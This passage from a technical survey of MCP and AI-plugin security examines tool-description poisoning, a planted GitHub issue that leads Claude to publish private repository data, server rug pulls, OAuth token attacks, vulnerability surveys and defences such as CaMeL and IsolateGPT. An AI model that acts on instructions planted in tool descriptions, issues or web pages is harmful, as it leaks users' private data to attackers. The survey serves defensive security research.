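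Neither Cursor nor Claude Desktop told users when a tool's description changed. A host can detect such changes by storing a fingerprint of the approved description and asking the user to approve the new one if it differs, as Invariant Labs recommended. This check uses ordinary code and does not rely on a model's judgement, but it would interrupt users whenever an honest developer reworded a description. It would also miss a remote server that changed its code and kept its description.

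The second missing check was on the message's recipient. The host asked for approval before sending the message, but the dialog identified the recipient only by phone number, and the stolen history was past the right-hand edge of the text box. Many users would have seen only a greeting to an unfamiliar number. If the host had compared the recipient with the person the user had named, it could have stopped the message without relying on the user to scroll.

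In a second experiment, the researchers used no malicious server. They sent the victim a WhatsApp message with similar instructions, which requires only a phone number, and waited for the assistant to list recent chats. Their original wording failed, but they obtained the victim's contacts after rewriting the message to mimic the format of the server's results. They suspected that models give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, perhaps because of how the models are trained. If so, a plugin's developer can carry out such an attack more easily than a stranger can.

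### Two tools with the same name

Each server chooses its own tool names, so a mail server and a malicious server can both offer a tool called "send_email". A host that identifies tools by name alone may pass the user's message to the wrong server. In April 2025, Willison warned that a hostile server could override or intercept calls meant for a trusted one.

The host can stop tools on different servers from having the same name by adding the server's name to each tool's name, as Cursor did in Invariant Labs' experiments. It can do this without interpreting any text. But in the same experiments, a malicious server redirected mail without copying the genuine mail tool's name. It described a supposed rule for using that tool, and Cursor then sent the message through the correct tool to the wrong person, even when the user had specified the recipient. A prefix also doesn't help when the model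 picks the wrong plugin, as ChatGPT did with Jio's and Tira's.

### A public comment opens private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) dispensed with malicious plugins altogether. On GitHub, anyone can post an issue, a bug report or comment, on a public repository. The researchers posted one with instructions for an AI assistant. The owner of the repository then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The model read the planted issue, opened the owner's private repositories and published information from them in a proposed change to the public one. Anyone could now read the names of the private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. (The owner was a demonstration account.)

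Claude Desktop asked for approval before each call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop watching. The more basic problem was that the server acted through the user's account and could therefore also reach private material, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* reports. The request concerned one public repository, and a token limited to it would have stopped the attack.

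GitHub's server had no bug, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison attributed the danger to a combination he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. The GitHub server supplied all three by itself, whereas in 2023 Rehberger had needed Zapier for the private data and WebPilot for the other two.

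Invariant Labs proposed letting an assistant work with only one repository per session. Software can enforce that rule whatever the model writes, and it would have stopped this theft. But it would also keep a developer from using one session to change a shared library and update the project that depends on it. The company was selling a product that would enforce the rule, but the reasoning does not depend on it.

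In August 2025 GitHub (2025) announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, access tokens and similar secrets. This is useful because a leaked token can let an attacker into a whole system. The scan would not have caught a salary or travel plans, which don't match the patterns such a scanner looks for.

### The 78.3% figure

Writers on MCP security often repeat that attacks succeed 78.3% of the time when a user has connected five servers. The figure comes from Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*. They adapted attacks from two existing test collections to MCP and added 137 of their own, for a total of 847 scenarios. Their models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. In one experiment they controlled one server and varied the total number:

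| Servers connected | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% |
| 2 | 58.4% |
| 3 | 67.1% |
| 5 | 78.3% |

A rise is plausible, because each extra server gives the attacker another set of functions to misuse. But one of the five servers was hostile from the start, so 78.3% is not the risk of using any five servers. All three models date from 2024. The paper does not report the number of trials for each row, so the margin of error is unknown.

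Maloyan and Namiot also compared MCP with the same tools connected without it. Attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time with MCP and 26.4% without it, and they blame the protocol's design. This is hard to accept as it stands, because a host that connects tools directly also puts all their results in one context, as ChatGPT did in 2023, and the paper does not establish what in MCP's messages would make a model so much more likely to follow an attacker's instructions. Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension to MCP that by default asks users to approve any flow of data between servers. One table gives attacks across servers a 31.7% success rate under such approval and 8.7% under a complete ban, but another gives 8.7% for the extension. The study supports a warning about combining servers, but not a precise estimate of the danger.

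### Familiar flaws in new software

Some MCP security problems in 2025 did not involve misleading a model. MCP Inspector, the MCP project's tool for testing servers, has a web interface and a helper on the developer's computer that can start other programs. Before version 0.14.1, released in June 2025, the helper accepted commands without checking who had sent them. If a developer visited a malicious website while Inspector was running, the site could make the browser send the helper a command, which the helper would run.

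This flaw is CVE-2025-49596 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It is a cross-site request forgery flaw, the type after which Rehberger named his plugin attack. The fix was conventional, and the helper now requires a secret token and checks where a request came from. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026) describes the same mistake in a WhatsApp server, whose local helper let callers send messages and steal files without logging in.

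Trail of Bits found that many MCP programs kept long-term keys for other services in unencrypted files that were often readable by every account on the computer. Storing keys this way let Invariant Labs' first attack obtain credentials, because one of the two files it stole was Cursor's list of servers and credentials.

Some attacks combined an old flaw with a misled model. Embrace the Red's *Security Advisory* describes one involving a Slack server that Anthropic had published and no longer maintains. An injected instruction could make the model put private data in the address of a link to the attacker's server and post the link in a private channel. Slack automatically fetches linked pages to show previews, so the data would reach the attacker even though only colleagues could see the message. ChatGPT had leaked conversations through images in much the same way two years earlier. The Slack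 server could have turned off previews for its own messages, whatever the model wrote.

The most notable malicious server of 2025 was postmark-mcp, a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. It resembled an official connector for Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software, but Postmark had not published it. After 15 harmless versions, its developer added a line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. The attack, which the security company Koi Security reported in September 2025, did not require deceiving a model.

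This rug pull changed the server's code but not the tool's description, so a fingerprint of the description would not have revealed it. A dialog showing the message the model had written would not have revealed it either, because the server added the copy afterwards. Blocking unknown internet addresses would not have helped, since the copies went out through Postmark's own service. Users had given the package a key that could send mail to anyone, and those who installed the new version ran it without anyone comparing it with the old one. The usual protection against a corrupted package is to stay on a fixed version and review updates before installing them, but Maloyan and Namiot reported that 73% of the 127 MCP server installation guides they examined told readers to run code straight from a GitHub address without verifying it.

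### How much of the trouble was new

Published vulnerability records mostly describe old kinds of mistakes. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 catalogue entries, which needed checking because MCP also stands for other things, and confirmed that 24 concerned the protocol. Most of the 24 involved command injection (an attacker's input becomes part of a command), path traversal (a request reaches files outside the permitted folder) or remote code execution. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected a broader set of 53 vulnerabilities in 45 open-source servers.

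Claims that MCP servers have new kinds of flaws sometimes depend on how researchers classify the flaws. Hasan and colleagues reported eight kinds of vulnerability in MCP servers, only three of which overlapped with traditional software. They counted a vulnerability as distinct if it was absent from lists of the most common problems in Python packages, JavaScript packages and deployment scripts. Yet they matched all eight to entries in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and the most common of the eight was leaving passwords and keys in the code.

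*Exposed by Design* (2026) describes some attacks as native to MCP. One is path traversal through a cursor, the marker a client sends back to request the next page of a long list. The attacker enters the bad value in a new place, but the attack depends on a familiar mistake, in which the server uses the value to open a file without checking it. Checking the value first still prevents this.

However, vulnerability records have their own bias, because they mainly cover faults that someone can repair in a particular product. The GitHub attack exploited no such fault, so the number of records could fall while attacks of that kind remained possible. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) separates traditional threats that MCP amplifies from novel ones, and sorts almost forty threats into twelve categories. This list is useful for planning defences, but it does not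 show how often each threat occurs. No study yet supports an estimate of the percentage of MCP security problems that are new.

Even the attacks on models were mostly older than MCP. ChatGPT plugins could already put commands in their descriptions, capture requests meant for other plugins, and change their descriptions after review.

The clearest technical addition is sampling, which lets a server request that the host run the model on text the server supplies. That text can be labeled as a user's message. The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse such requests, but Maloyan and Namiot found no requirement in it that hosts show where the text came from. They reported that attacks through sampling succeeded 67.2% of the time, though this figure has the same uncertainties as their others.

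MCP changed the older attacks less than it changed the conditions for carrying them out. Local servers ran third-party code on the same machines as users' files, and people could combine servers that no single company had reviewed. A fix in one host, such as Cursor, did not protect users of other hosts.

### What surveys of servers have counted

Hasan and colleagues provided the most cited figures on how common these problems are. In March 2025 they collected 1,899 open-source servers from Anthropic's list and GitHub. They dropped projects with fewer than ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and ran SonarQube, a general tool for finding faults in code, on the remaining 583. It reported vulnerabilities in 42 (7.2%).

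To check for tool poisoning, the researchers used mcp-scan, a scanner from Invariant Labs. It needs a working installation of each server, so they drew a random sample of 83 and managed to scan 73. The reported 5.5% therefore represents four servers, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The scanner flags possible poisoning, which does not prove that a developer meant harm. It also reads only tool descriptions. While installing the servers, the researchers noticed that one for Apple's Notes application required access to the whole disk, which mcp-scan did not flag.

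The 7.2% is weak evidence that MCP servers are safer than Python packages, 46% of which had at least one security issue in an earlier study. The two studies used different tools and definitions, and the typical MCP server had fewer than a thousand lines of code, making it much smaller than an ordinary open-source project.

Later surveys covered other samples. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used language models to read the code of about 19,000 servers, and *Exposed by Design* contacted live servers on the internet.

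| Survey | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 servers | General code scanner | 42 with a vulnerability (7.2%) |
| Hasan and colleagues | 73 servers | Scanner for MCP descriptions | 4 with possible tool poisoning (5.5%) |
| Trend Micro | About 19,000 servers | Language models reading code | 17,558 suspected flaws before checking |
| *Exposed by Design* | Live servers on the internet | Connecting and testing | 91.8% without an OAuth login |

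Neither of the later surveys repeats Hasan and colleagues' study, so the table cannot show whether servers became safer or more dangerous. Trend Micro's experience also suggests treating unchecked counts with caution. Its first pass found 17,558 suspected flaws, nearly one for every server, and a second pass with the same model reduced that to just over 15,000. An agent running on a different model then checked a random 2,287 of them and accepted only 438, or 19%.

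The lack of OAuth that *Exposed by Design* reports is not always a security flaw, since a server that offers only public weather data needs no login. But the survey also found 687 tools that could run system commands with no access control, which is dangerous on any server. Of the servers it had confirmed, 41.6% disappeared between two measurements about three days apart, so even a careful count soon goes out of date.

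The share of servers with a flaw also does not measure the share of use affected. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 projects from six online directories and classed more than half as abandoned or of little value. Flaws in those projects may affect almost nobody, while one flaw in a popular server could affect thousands of people.

TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* compared security findings for 9,695 servers with their popularity, activity and verification badges, and found that none of these was a reliable sign of security. Servers with a badge had nearly as many issues on average as those without. In Hasan and colleagues' smaller sample, SonarQube found no vulnerabilities in the 61 servers that companies maintained for their own products. That result covers only ordinary coding faults, however, and Invariant Labs used GitHub's own server to reach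 private repositories even though it had no such faults.

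## March 2025 to July 2026: authorization is added to the protocol

The first version of MCP gave remote servers no standard way to determine whose account a request concerned or what that person had agreed to. Four revisions between March 2025 and July 2026 added one using OAuth, the standard ChatGPT plugins had already used to link accounts. Each revision also blocked a way to steal or misuse access tokens.

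### How a client gets a token

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a document from the company's file store, a remote MCP server that the assistant has never contacted. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the steps in such a request under the current rules. The request involves the user, the client, the MCP server and an authorization server, which logs users in and issues tokens.

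1. The client sends its request without a token. The MCP server refuses and points to a document that names the authorization server it trusts.
2. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. The user logs in and sees a consent screen with the client's name and the access it wants.
3. If the user agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code.
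4. The client sends the code directly to the authorization server and receives an access token in exchange.
5. The client attaches the token to every request from then on. Each time, the MCP server checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, names this server, and covers the operation.

The code in step 3 passes through the browser, where an attacker might intercept it. A mechanism called PKCE makes a stolen code useless on its own. The client generates a random secret, sends only a hash of it in step 2, and reveals the secret in step 4.

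The host's ordinary code does all of the client's work here, and the model takes no part in it.

### March 2025: a shared way to log in

The 26 March revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) adopted OAuth 2.1, a draft that combines the basic OAuth rules with later security advice. To protect authorization codes, the revision required all clients to use PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) and servers to check the address where they send each code.

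The revision also recommended dynamic client registration. A developer who wants to connect an application to a service normally registers it in advance and receives an ID. But an MCP user can point a client at a server that the client's developer has never heard of. With dynamic registration, the client sends its name and return address to the authorization server when it first connects, and receives an ID immediately.

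Authorization was optional in March 2025 and is still optional in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). The rules apply only to servers that communicate over the web. Local servers take their credentials from the settings of the computer they run on, so the framework did nothing about third-party programs running on the same computers as users' files.

The March rules did not tie a token to the server the client had requested it for. Their main example also had the MCP server issue its own tokens, so a plugin developer might have to build a login system. The June revision separated the role of issuing tokens from that of the MCP server. Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist who worked on the specification, noted that MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or log users in.

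### June 2025: a token for one server

The more important change in June was a requirement to follow RFC 8707, an existing OAuth standard. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) says the requirement is meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. A blog post written just before the release, den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec*, uses a travel service as an example to explain the attack.

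The attacker sets up a server whose address looks like the real travel service's but has a capital I in place of a lowercase l. A user copies the false address from a web page into an MCP client. When the client looks up where to log in, the false server returns a copy of the real server's document, which names the real authorization server. The user sees the genuine login page and approves access. Under the March rules, the client could receive a token that the real travel service accepts, and would then send it to the false server. The attacker could use the token to open the user's bookings.

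RFC 8707 requires the client to state the address of the server it is connected to, both when it requests the code and when it exchanges the code for a token. The client works out this address itself, so the false server cannot substitute the real server's address for its own. The authorization server can refuse an address it doesn't recognise or show it to the user. If it issues a token anyway, it records the false server's address as the token's audience, which is the only server that should accept the token. When the attacker presents the token to the real travel service, the service must reject it.

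This protection depends on the authorization server, which may belong to another company. A server that does not support RFC 8707 ignores the address and issues an ordinary token, so den.dev called the measure "best-effort". A year later, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) still describes the benefit as limited to authorization servers that support the standard.

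The June rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025) also forbade MCP servers from passing a client's token to another service. If the file store needs a separate search service, it must get its own token for that service. Otherwise, one stolen token might work at every service in the chain, and the search service's logs would not show who really called it.

Another rule addressed the confused deputy problem. Some MCP servers connect many clients to one outside service and identify themselves to it with a single fixed ID. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains how an attacker can exploit this. Once a user has approved the MCP server, the outside service may leave a cookie in the user's browser and skip the consent screen next time. The attacker registers a new client with the MCP server and sends the user a link. When the user opens it, the outside service finds the cookie and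 skips the consent screen, and the MCP server sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker's address. To prevent this, the MCP server must ask for the user's consent separately for each client.

That fix is straightforward because the server can keep a list of the clients each user has approved, whereas a host has no list of the messages a user wants to send. In articles on MCP, the claim that the specification prevents confused deputy attacks refers to the kind that uses the cookie, not the kind in which a web page misleads the model.

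Since June 2025, clients have had to name the server a token is intended for, and servers have had to reject tokens meant for others, as *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* (Gupta) also points out. Some articles also misdate these rules. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) lists audience checks among the changes of July 2026.

### November 2025: an identity for the client

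A consent screen helps only if it shows the right application's name. With dynamic registration, the client supplies its own name, so a malicious client can call itself Claude Desktop. A Model Context Protocol blog post on client registration describes this risk and several practical problems. For example, a person who uses the same application on two computers creates two registrations, and anyone on the internet can fill the authorization server's database with new registrations.

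The November revision recommended client ID metadata documents instead. The client's ID is now the web address of a short file on its developer's site. The file lists the client's name and the addresses to which an authorization server may send codes. The authorization server fetches the file, confirms that the ID in it matches the file's address, and checks that the requested return address is listed. An attacker who uses Claude's ID therefore cannot have the code sent to another website. If the attacker publishes a separate file, the authorization server can block that file's domain or show it to the user.

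The method is weaker for desktop programs, which often receive the code at an address on the user's own computer. Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, acknowledge that a malicious program on the same computer can give the genuine client's ID and listen at the same local address. The authorization server then fetches the correct file, the user sees the correct name, and the malicious program receives the code. Carleton and Parecki leave a full solution outside their proposal and note that dynamic registration has the same weakness. The underlying standard, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, is also unfinished, and Parecki and Smith (2026) published another draft on 2 November 2026.

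The same revision let clients request access in stages. If a token does not cover an operation, the server can reply with the missing scope, and the client can ask the user to approve it. This suits least privilege, since a client can begin with read permission and request write permission only when needed. But a server does not have to specify which scopes a request requires. If it doesn't, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) directs the client to request every scope the server lists, because a general-purpose client lacks the information to choose among them. The user must then judge the whole list on the consent screen.

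### July 2026: checking who sent the code

The July revision addresses mix-up attacks, in which a client sends one authorization server's code to another. For example, a user might connect a client to a malicious MCP server that has its own authorization server. The client opens the attacker's login page, which redirects the browser to the login page of the user's real mail service. The user approves, and the mail service returns a code to the client. The client has the attacker's authorization server on record for this login, so it sends the code there, along with the PKCE secret. The attacker can then exchange both for a token that grants access to the user's mail.

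Under RFC 9207, the authorization server adds its identifier, called `iss` for issuer, to the response that carries the code. The client compares this with the identifier it has on record and stops if they differ. In the example, the response would contain the mail service's identifier, but the client would have the attacker's server on record.

OAuth's other standard defence against mix-up attacks is to use a different return address for each authorization server. Lauber (2026), in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, explains that this is impossible with client ID metadata documents, the method MCP had adopted in November, because a fixed file cannot list an address for every authorization server the client may meet.

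Clients must check the identifier when they receive one, but authorization servers are only advised to send it. Lauber chose the weaker wording because not all servers send it yet. If the mail service leaves the identifier out, and the attacker's server has not advertised that it sends one, the specification lets the client proceed and the attack works as before. A later revision of Model Context Protocol is expected to require the identifier.

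Clients must now also store their credentials separately for each authorization server and never reuse them with another. The revision deprecated dynamic registration, which will keep working for at least twelve months. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, observes that none of the July changes introduced a fundamentally new authorization concept. For example, Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett (2022) had published the issuer check four years earlier, in *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification* (RFC 9207). Dissanayaka writes that the November revision already encouraged the check, but that revision's list of standards omits RFC 9207 and its diagram of the login process does not show the check.

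### The end of sessions

The largest change in July was to how clients and servers communicate. Previously, they began with a handshake, and the server could assign the client a session ID to send with later requests. A company running a server on many machines had to send each request to the machine that held the session, or give all the machines shared storage. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) reports the removal of both the handshake and the session. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client details, so any machine can answer it.

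The maintainers made this change for reliability and scale. According to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), developers had asked for it more than almost any other. The announcement also mentions a benefit for gateways, the checkpoints that some companies place between their hosts and outside servers. The tool's name is now in a header, so a gateway can block a tool without parsing the rest of the message.

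A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart, now creates an identifier called a handle. The model receives the handle in one tool's result and passes it as an argument in the next call. The maintainers found this better than a hidden session because "the model can see the handle and thread it between tools".

Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, considers that visibility dangerous. Instructions planted in a work ticket could make the model reveal a handle or use one that the attacker supplies, and Kale regards such a handle as a valid credential. Kale also argues that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the computers where hosts run, where network security tools cannot monitor it. An extension called MCP Apps now also lets servers supply interactive pages for the host to display. An attacker might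 store a malicious script in one, but the host confines these pages, which limits the damage.

The specification's security guidance forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, so it does not support the claim that a handle is a credential. It advises servers to link each handle to the user named in the verified token, and a server that does this will reject a handle stolen from another account. Clients have had to send the token with every request since March 2025, so removing sessions did not remove a login check. Kale is right that protection against stolen handles depends on each developer writing the check that the handle and token belong to the same user. That check cannot help when an injected instruction makes a user's model misuse that user's own handle, because the handle and token then match.

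The revision also deprecated sampling. Its eventual removal will close a route for injected text, but developers whose servers need a model will have to arrange and pay for their own access. The Italian company noze objects in its blog post *MCP 2026-07-28* that this shifts responsibility and cost to people who build servers.

Developers can now also build tools that pause to ask the user a question without keeping a connection open. A representative of the database company Supabase said in the announcement that its server would use this to have users confirm queries that delete data.

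### What deployed servers and OpenAI require

No published survey appears to measure how many servers check a token's audience or how many clients check the issuer. Indirect evidence suggests that many do not. Most of the live servers in the *Exposed by Design* survey had no OAuth login, so they had no token audience to check. Kale cites a scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the internet in late April 2026.

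The official toolkits for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# supported the July revision the day it was released, and Anthropic began adding it to Claude's products. This makes it easier for new software to comply, but existing servers won't change until their operators update them. Authorization servers may take longer. WorkOS, which sells login services, describes the issuer check as under-deployed four years after its publication.

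OpenAI now asks plugin builders who connect users' outside accounts to use the OAuth 2.1 authorization code flow. For client registration, it prefers client ID metadata documents where the authorization server supports them. It also accepts dynamic registration, which MCP has deprecated, where the server does not support these documents or the builder chooses dynamic registration. The plugin must verify the token's scopes on every tool call and reject expired or malformed tokens. OpenAI also tells builders to check all inputs on the server, including those the model supplied, and to require human confirmation for irreversible operations.

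### A valid token in the mail example

The assistant with a page reader and a mail plugin is still open to attack even if both plugins and the host follow every requirement of the July 2026 revision. Once the user has allowed the assistant to read and send mail, text on a web page can cause the model to forward the user's latest message to a stranger.

| Question | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
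| Did the expected authorization server send the code? | Client | Yes |
| Is the token genuine and unexpired? | Mail server | Yes |
| Is it meant for this mail server? | Mail server | Yes |
| Does it permit sending mail? | Mail server | Yes |
| Did the user want this message sent to this address? | Nobody | |

The mail server sends the message. The user gave consent once, when linking the account, and the model may write hundreds of calls afterwards. As Dissanayaka says of a valid OAuth grant, "It does not tell you the agent should have wanted it." A gateway could detect that the model called the mail-sending tool, but the user may use that tool every day.

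Authorization keeps out callers who have no token, limits what a server can do with a token it receives, and lets a user withdraw an assistant's access without changing a password. But it doesn't affect the text in tool descriptions or results, so tool poisoning and indirect prompt injection work as before. It also cannot stop a malicious server from misusing access the user meant to give it, as postmark-mcp did when it copied its users' email.

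Narrower scopes would help in some cases. If the user had allowed the assistant only to read mail, its attempt to forward a message would fail, and the client would probably ask the user for permission to send. A user who had asked only for a summary might well be suspicious. The model cannot approve the request itself, because the request appears on the authorization server's own page. But Rehberger's 2023 attack would still succeed, since it needed only to read the mail and load a web address.

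Permissions also tend to accumulate. Under the July rules, a client that asks for a new scope should request all its earlier scopes again, so that it keeps the access it needs for other operations. A user who lets the assistant send one invitation therefore also gives it the access needed to forward mail to a stranger, for as long as the client can renew the token.

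## 2023 to 2026: designs that limit what a misled model can do

Nobody in the mail example checks whether the user wanted the message sent. Developers can train models to recognise planted instructions, but even a model that resists most of them will still follow some. Since 2023 several groups of researchers have assumed that attackers will sometimes mislead the model, and have designed the software around it so that a misled model can do little damage.

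### Two models, only one with tools

Willison (2023) proposed an early design of this kind in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, a month after OpenAI announced plugins. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can call tools, but never reads anything a stranger might have written. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them.

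If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1 and returns only the name. When the privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1, the controller passes the actual text to the quarantined model and stores the output as $VAR2. The privileged model then sends a command to display $VAR2. If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only produce text, which the privileged model never receives.

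Willison made one exception and allowed the quarantined model to return a choice from a fixed list, because the controller can check that the answer is on the list.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It complicates the software and makes the assistant clumsier, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. An attacker could also use a poisoned summary to trick the user into pasting private data into a website the attacker controls.

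### A separate model for each plugin

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) develops a suggestion from the 2023 study of ChatGPT plugins, whose three authors also worked on the new paper. Each plugin runs in an isolated compartment, called a spoke, with its own instance of the model. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses a plugin and passes that plugin the context it needs. Plugins can cooperate only by sending requests in a predefined format through the hub, with the user's permission.

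IsolateGPT assumes an attacker who can publish a malicious plugin or plant text where an honest plugin will read it. In one example, a ride-hailing plugin instructs the model to inflate a rival's fares. IsolateGPT runs the rival in a separate spoke, which that instruction can't reach.

In the mail example, the planted request may mislead the page reader's model, but that model has no mail plugin. It has to go through the hub, and the user sees that the page reader is trying to use the mail account, which is odd after a request for a summary. The protection is weaker when the user wants the two plugins to work together and expects to see this. It also does nothing inside a single plugin, such as GitHub's MCP server, which would handle strangers' comments and private code in the same spoke.

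On a set of standard test requests, IsolateGPT did everything that an unisolated version did, and its overhead was under 30% for about three-quarters of the requests.

### How AgentDojo keeps score

Comparing such designs requires a shared test, and many later papers use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates an office suite with mail and calendar, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending the user's money to the attacker. It paired every task with every goal in the same setting, which made 629 security cases. Each case plants the attacker's text where the agent will read it while doing the task.

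AgentDojo reports three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker reaches the goal.

Ordinary code computes the scores from the agent's answer and the final state of the simulated mailbox or bank account. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because the planted text might fool it too.

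In 2024, the models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested on AgentDojo completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases. An agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the share of tasks completed. A low rate against AgentDojo's original attacks is also weak evidence that a defence works, because those attacks were general-purpose. Debenedetti and colleagues expected researchers to add new attacks aimed at each defence.

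### CaMeL writes the plan first

In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which identified a flaw in the two-model design. Willison (2025) accepted the criticism and explained it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, but if an attacker has tampered with them, it extracts the attacker's address instead. The privileged model, which sees only a variable name, then sends the document to the attacker, even though the assistant calls only the tools that the task needs.

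The paper proposes CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It does this before the system opens any untrusted document, so nothing in a document can add a step. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It calls the tools and gives the quarantined model any untrusted text, along with the required format of its answer, such as an email address.

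The interpreter also labels every value with its source and who may read it, labels the paper calls capabilities. An address extracted from an email inherits the email's label. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a Python function. The policy for sending mail might require a trusted recipient. If the recipient is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

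For the page reader and the mail plugin, a request to summarise a page would produce a program along these lines:

```
page = fetch_page(address_from_user)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this page", page)
show_user(summary)
```

The planted request to forward the user's latest message reaches only the quarantined model. It may corrupt the summary, but the program has no line that reads or sends mail, and the page cannot add one.

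If the user also wants the summary sent to a colleague, Ana, the program has another line that sends it. The policy allows the message because the user supplied Ana's address. But the summary comes from the page, so the attacker can still influence the message's text and could use it to tell Ana something false.

The user might instead ask the assistant to mail the summary to the contact address on the page. That address carries the page's label, so the interpreter stops and asks for approval. The interpreter cannot verify that the address is genuine, and the user may not know either.

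### What CaMeL costs

The paper says that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. That is generous, since CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks, according to Tallam and Miller's *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, describes CaMeL as much more secure on AgentDojo than several earlier defences, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness.

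CaMeL did worse when other researchers adapted it to different tests. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) compares seven defences on 90 tasks, using attacks that tamper with the user's task. With CaMeL, attacks succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time, but agents completed only about 13% of the tasks, with or without an attack. The researchers wrote the policies and trust labels for their own tools, so the low completion rate partly reflects their choices.

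Small models may be unable to write the program that CaMeL runs. In one example from *CapLite* (2026), CaMeL used Qwen3-1.7B for a Slack task that involved no attack. It made 30 model calls and never ran a tool. With Granite-4.2-8B, it received no code to run.

Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, estimate that the second model roughly doubles the number of model calls. They also expect an assistant that processes ten emails to take more than ten seconds, based on the speed of GPT-4. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the delay should be shorter today.

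The work of writing policies will not shrink in the same way. The CaMeL paper lists the need to specify and maintain them as a limitation, and Tallam and Miller expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. *SPA* (2026) points out that the guarantee in such systems is only as good as each tool's policy. It is not obvious who should write the policies for plugins. The plugin's developer knows what the tool does but may be dishonest, and the host's developer may never have heard of the plugin.

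### Attacks outside the guarantee

CaMeL's program determines which tools can run and in what order, but it cannot ensure that the quarantined model's answers are true. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker could exploit this. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner never sees the screen, so it writes branches for every situation it can foresee, such as closing a cookie banner if one appears. A separate vision model reports what is on the screen, and the interpreter picks a branch based on that report.

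In one attack, an advertisement contains a fake cookie banner. The vision model detects a banner, the program clicks on it as planned, and the browser opens the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker chooses which of the program's existing branches runs, without adding any instructions. CaMeL's policies might have limited the damage, but the researchers left them out because a click at a point on the screen has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

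Their programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, and the system retained up to 57% of the performance of the strongest models. Programs for AgentDojo tasks averaged 52 lines and 4 branches, so AgentDojo suits designs that plan ahead. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer test suite, AgentDyn, with longer tasks that require the agent to change its plans. Some contain helpful instructions from third parties, which CaMeL's planner would never read.

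Data can also leak without passing through a forbidden call. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that loads a page N times, where N is a secret number. Whoever runs the page's server can learn the number by counting the visits. CaMeL also trusts the user's request completely, so instructions that a user unknowingly pastes from a hostile page go straight to the planner.

### Six patterns for narrower assistants

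*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) examined which assistants developers could already build safely. Its guiding rule is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six design patterns that follow this rule, two of which generalise Willison's design and CaMeL.

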